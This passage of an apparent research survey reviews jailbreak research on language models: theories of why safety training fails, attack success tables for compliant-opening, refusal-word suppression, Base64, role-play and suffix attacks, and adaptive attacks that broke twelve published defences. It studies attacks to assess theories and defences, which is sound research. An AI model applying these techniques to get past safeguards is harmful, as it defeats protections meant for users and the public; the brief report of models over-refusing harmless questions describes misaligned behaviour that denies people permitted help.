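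$$C = \min_k \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} -\log p_k(x_t)$$

If every prompt has a $p_k$ of 0.5 for one method and 0.01 for another, the averages are about 0.7 and 4.6. The minimum is 0.7, so the prompts look familiar. If the two values are instead 0.02 and 0.01, the minimum rises to about 3.9. The detector raises an alarm when $C$ stays above a threshold for three steps in a row.

This detector recognised 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream recognised 64.8%. When Qian and colleagues added either one to an existing safeguard, the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that the system flagged rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. After an attacker changes method, the ten-prompt version takes 12 prompts to stop being affected by the old ones, so it offers little protection against someone who succeeds on the first try.

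Detection methods can also miss familiar attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes and language-model classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks, and every method missed at least 1% of a set of existing jailbreaks.

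## Predictions made without looking inside the model

An internal account deserves little credit for a correct forecast if people could have made it just as early without examining activations. In July 2023, eleven months before the papers on the refusal direction and shallow safety alignment, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced jailbreaks to the way developers train chat models (*Jailbroken*). They had only black-box access to the commercial models they studied, so they inferred the causes from prompts and answers.

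### Two causes of failure

Wei and colleagues call the first cause competing objectives. A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these objectives in conflict. The model can then produce only a harmful answer or a response that its other training heavily penalises.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining text is much more varied than the examples used in safety training, so a model can understand some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse.

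The team built attacks from both ideas. They exploited competing objectives by telling the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, or to avoid the words it usually uses to refuse. These instructions look harmless, so the model should follow them, and text that begins by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal. They exploited mismatched generalization by writing requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, or by placing them among unrelated tasks.

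They tried 32 harmful requests, drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They labelled the answers by hand and counted those that were harmful and on topic, whether or not they were accurate. The table gives the attack success rates (ASRs) in percent.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Demanded opening, compliant | 22 | 0 | 28 |
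| Demanded opening, plain greeting | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rules against refusal wording | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| The same rules reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base64 request and answer | 34 | 38 | 3 |
| Request among unrelated tasks | 44 | 47 | 25 |
| Strongest combination | 94 | 81 | 3 |
| AIM, a role-play prompt | 75 | 0 | 97 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The greeting and the reversed rules are controls that test whether any added instruction can distract a model from refusing. If so, the controls should have worked too. The evidence is clearer for the rules than for the compliant opening. On GPT-4, the compliant opening succeeded on seven requests and the greeting on two, though the gap was wider on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

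Encoding requests in Base64 rarely jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not decode them, and 91% of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers to the request. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could decode them. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not eliminate jailbreaks, since safety training might not cover the new abilities that larger models gain.

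They also tested their best attacks on 317 further requests, which they did not look at until they had finished collecting the data. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so the attacks were not tailored to the original 32.

### Which later attacks the two causes covered

Wei and colleagues listed translation among the ways to disguise a request, and wrote that in many such cases the model still follows the request but its safety training fails to carry over. Yong's and Deng's teams measured this for translation three months later. The earlier claim therefore counts as a prediction, though a loose one, because Wei and colleagues did not test translation or say which languages would work. Success varied widely between languages. Developers probably have the least safety data for low-resource languages, but models also understand those languages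 less well, and the theory doesn't specify which languages have the widest gap between the model's understanding and its safety training.

They named and tested prompts that demand a particular opening to the model's reply. Their study did not cover prefilling, because it did not let attackers alter the message history, but their explanation applies to it unchanged. A year later, Qi and colleagues' account of shallow alignment used the same idea and added ways to measure the effect and train against it.

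None of the attacks that Wei and colleagues tested changed a request's tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed their past-tense attack to mismatched generalization after finding it, and took the success of fine-tuning on past-tense examples as confirmation. They also wrote that refusal training generalizes across languages but not across tenses, while listing low-resource languages among the known failures of generalization. Mismatched generalization is compatible with all of these findings, so nobody could have used it to predict that the past tense in particular would work.

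The difficulty lies in how people apply the idea. Let $P$ be the set of requests that a model can understand and answer, and $S$ the set on which its safety training takes effect. Mismatched generalization places jailbreaks in

$$P \setminus S$$

which means the requests in $P$ that are not in $S$. If the only way to find out what belongs to $S$ is to see what the model refuses, every successful jailbreak lands in this set automatically. A real prediction needs an independent estimate of $S$, such as a count of the kinds of request in the safety training data. Companies seldom publish those data, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

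Researchers still use the two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but says the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists when each is used alone, much as Wei and colleagues did.

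They also warned, more specifically, that a filter less capable than the model it protects would miss attacks the model can understand. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1 models, input filters blocked an average of 78% of direct requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. This result fits the warning, although outsiders don't know how capable those filters were.

### The conjecture about text attacks

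In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues published a forecast that other researchers soon confirmed (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). They ran two existing algorithms that search for text that makes a model produce toxic words. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid such output. The low success rates meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the algorithms were poor.

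To find out which, the researchers built puzzles that they knew had solutions. They used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2, an older model, produce an unlikely token, then tested whether the algorithms could find any string that did the same. The better algorithm solved 11.1% of the puzzles and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The attacks' failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

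The team then attacked models that accept images. An attacker can adjust pixels almost continuously, which makes the search much easier than with words, and the attack succeeded every time on all the models tested. This showed that some input vectors could make these models produce harmful text, so perhaps some sequences of words could too. The team conjectured that "stronger attacks will succeed in making text-only aligned models behave harmfully".

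GCG suffixes followed the next month in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), where they elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude.

The conjecture specified a kind of attack and a kind of target, and it went against the apparent evidence that text attacks failed. It deserves credit as a prediction that came true. Its timing is less impressive, because Carlini and Nasr also co-authored the suffix paper and may have known how that work was going when they published the conjecture.

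Carlini's team used the model's weights in their searches but offered no account of how refusal works. Their method relied on the observation that a model that begins with harmful text will go on producing it. Zou and colleagues credit both Carlini's and Wei's teams for the related idea of aiming the search at a compliant opening. Zou and colleagues' attack, GCG, therefore derives partly from a behavioural account.

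### A forecast that is nearly always right

People who work on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs meant to make models fail, expect a new defence to stop working once someone designs an attack for it. Nasr and colleagues recall that simple attacks regularly broke published defences for image classifiers, defences against poisoned training data, and methods for making models forget.

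In their own tests of 12 defences for language models, they continued the pattern by breaking all 12. Most of the attacks had success rates above 90%, although most of the defences were originally reported to have rates near zero. Two of the defences try to keep a model on its user's task when it reads untrusted text, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request at the end. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Another defence adds an optimised safety prompt to stop jailbreaks, but an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning got past it 98% of the time.

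The rule has a good record, but the fall of all 12 defences doesn't prove that every defence will fall. If only 78% of defences fell, all 12 in a random sample would still fall about one time in twenty, and these weren't chosen at random. Anyone who applied the rule to representation rerouting in June 2024 would have made a better forecast than the defence's designers, who relied on an argument about activations. Schwinn and Geisler had much the same expectation when they attacked the rerouted models' input vectors.

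Yet the rule says almost nothing about any particular defence. Let $F$ be the forecast that a defence will fall. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after someone hears it:

$$\frac{P(\text{falls} \mid F)}{P(\text{holds} \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid \text{falls})}{P(F \mid \text{holds})} \times \frac{P(\text{falls})}{P(\text{holds})}$$

A forecaster who predicts that every defence will fall makes that prediction with probability 1 whether the defence will fall or hold. The first fraction on the right is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. If 95% of defences fall, the odds are 19 to 1 both before and after the forecast. The forecaster will be right 95% of the time, and someone with perfect insight would be right only five percentage points more often. A long run of such correct forecasts is poor evidence that the forecaster understands anything about the defences.

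Suppose instead that each defence has one main weakness, equally likely to be suffixes, translation, rephrasing or conversation. If a forecaster names the right one 70% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, the forecast raises the probability that the named weakness is the main one from 25% to 70%. A developer could use that forecast to decide what to test first. The general rule would not have given rerouting's designers a reason to worry more about conversations than about suffixes, which mostly failed against rerouting.

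The rule is still very informative for anyone who takes a reported attack success rate near zero at face value. A developer who wants to rely on a new defence should assume it will be broken unless there is strong evidence otherwise. An argument from the model's internals that the defence will hold would deserve far more credit than the rule if the defence did hold.

### How people find attacks now

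Most methods of searching for jailbreaks don't need a theory of refusal. Nasr and colleagues describe four: following gradients computed from the model's weights, training an attacker model by reinforcement learning, mutating prompts and keeping the best, and asking people to write attacks. Only the gradient method needs the weights. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable for language models and generally recommend the others. In their study, more than 500 participants in an online contest produced 265 successful attacks on a defence that marks trusted text and 178 on one that repeats the request.

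In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model against copies of the target whose refusals they had weakened by fine-tuning. This method requires access to the weights but does not read activations. The successful prompts they inspected often used familiar devices such as expert roles and coursework.

Internal measurements can make the search for jailbreaks more efficient. Ben-Tov and colleagues nearly doubled the average reach of GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 by favouring those that dominated the model's attention. But GCG already existed, and people found the past-tense, translation and conversation attacks by writing prompts and reading the answers.

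### What an internal account can add

Interpretability researchers could reply that an internal account has uses besides forecasting attacks. A behavioural account can explain that safety training missed some kind of request, but it doesn't identify anything in the model that a person could change. The refusal direction is something a person can change, and the weight edit that removes it is the best evidence for this reply. Nobody could have derived that edit from competing objectives or mismatched generalization.

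Mismatched generalization lacks an independent estimate of where safety training takes effect. An internal account might also provide one, because researchers could measure the strength of the refusal signal on a new kind of request without having to judge the answers. So far this has worked better within a family of attacks than between families. For untested languages, Ivanova's internal measure ranked the failures no better than a public table of how much data each language has.

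The case that internal accounts help developers fix jailbreaks is more mixed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped the past-tense attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a few hundred examples and no knowledge of its activations. But such fixes cover only the attacks that someone has thought to include. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every persona-based role-play attack from the jailbreak-sharing site had a success rate at or near zero against that model, but requests encoded in Base64 or hidden among other tasks still often succeeded.

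Training on examples can also make a model refuse too much. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question about a mythical creature when it was placed in some of the role-play prompts, and the repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo had a similar problem. Internal accounts may help most to reduce this problem, since *HARC*'s training on internal signals led to far fewer wrong refusals than ordinary refusal training.
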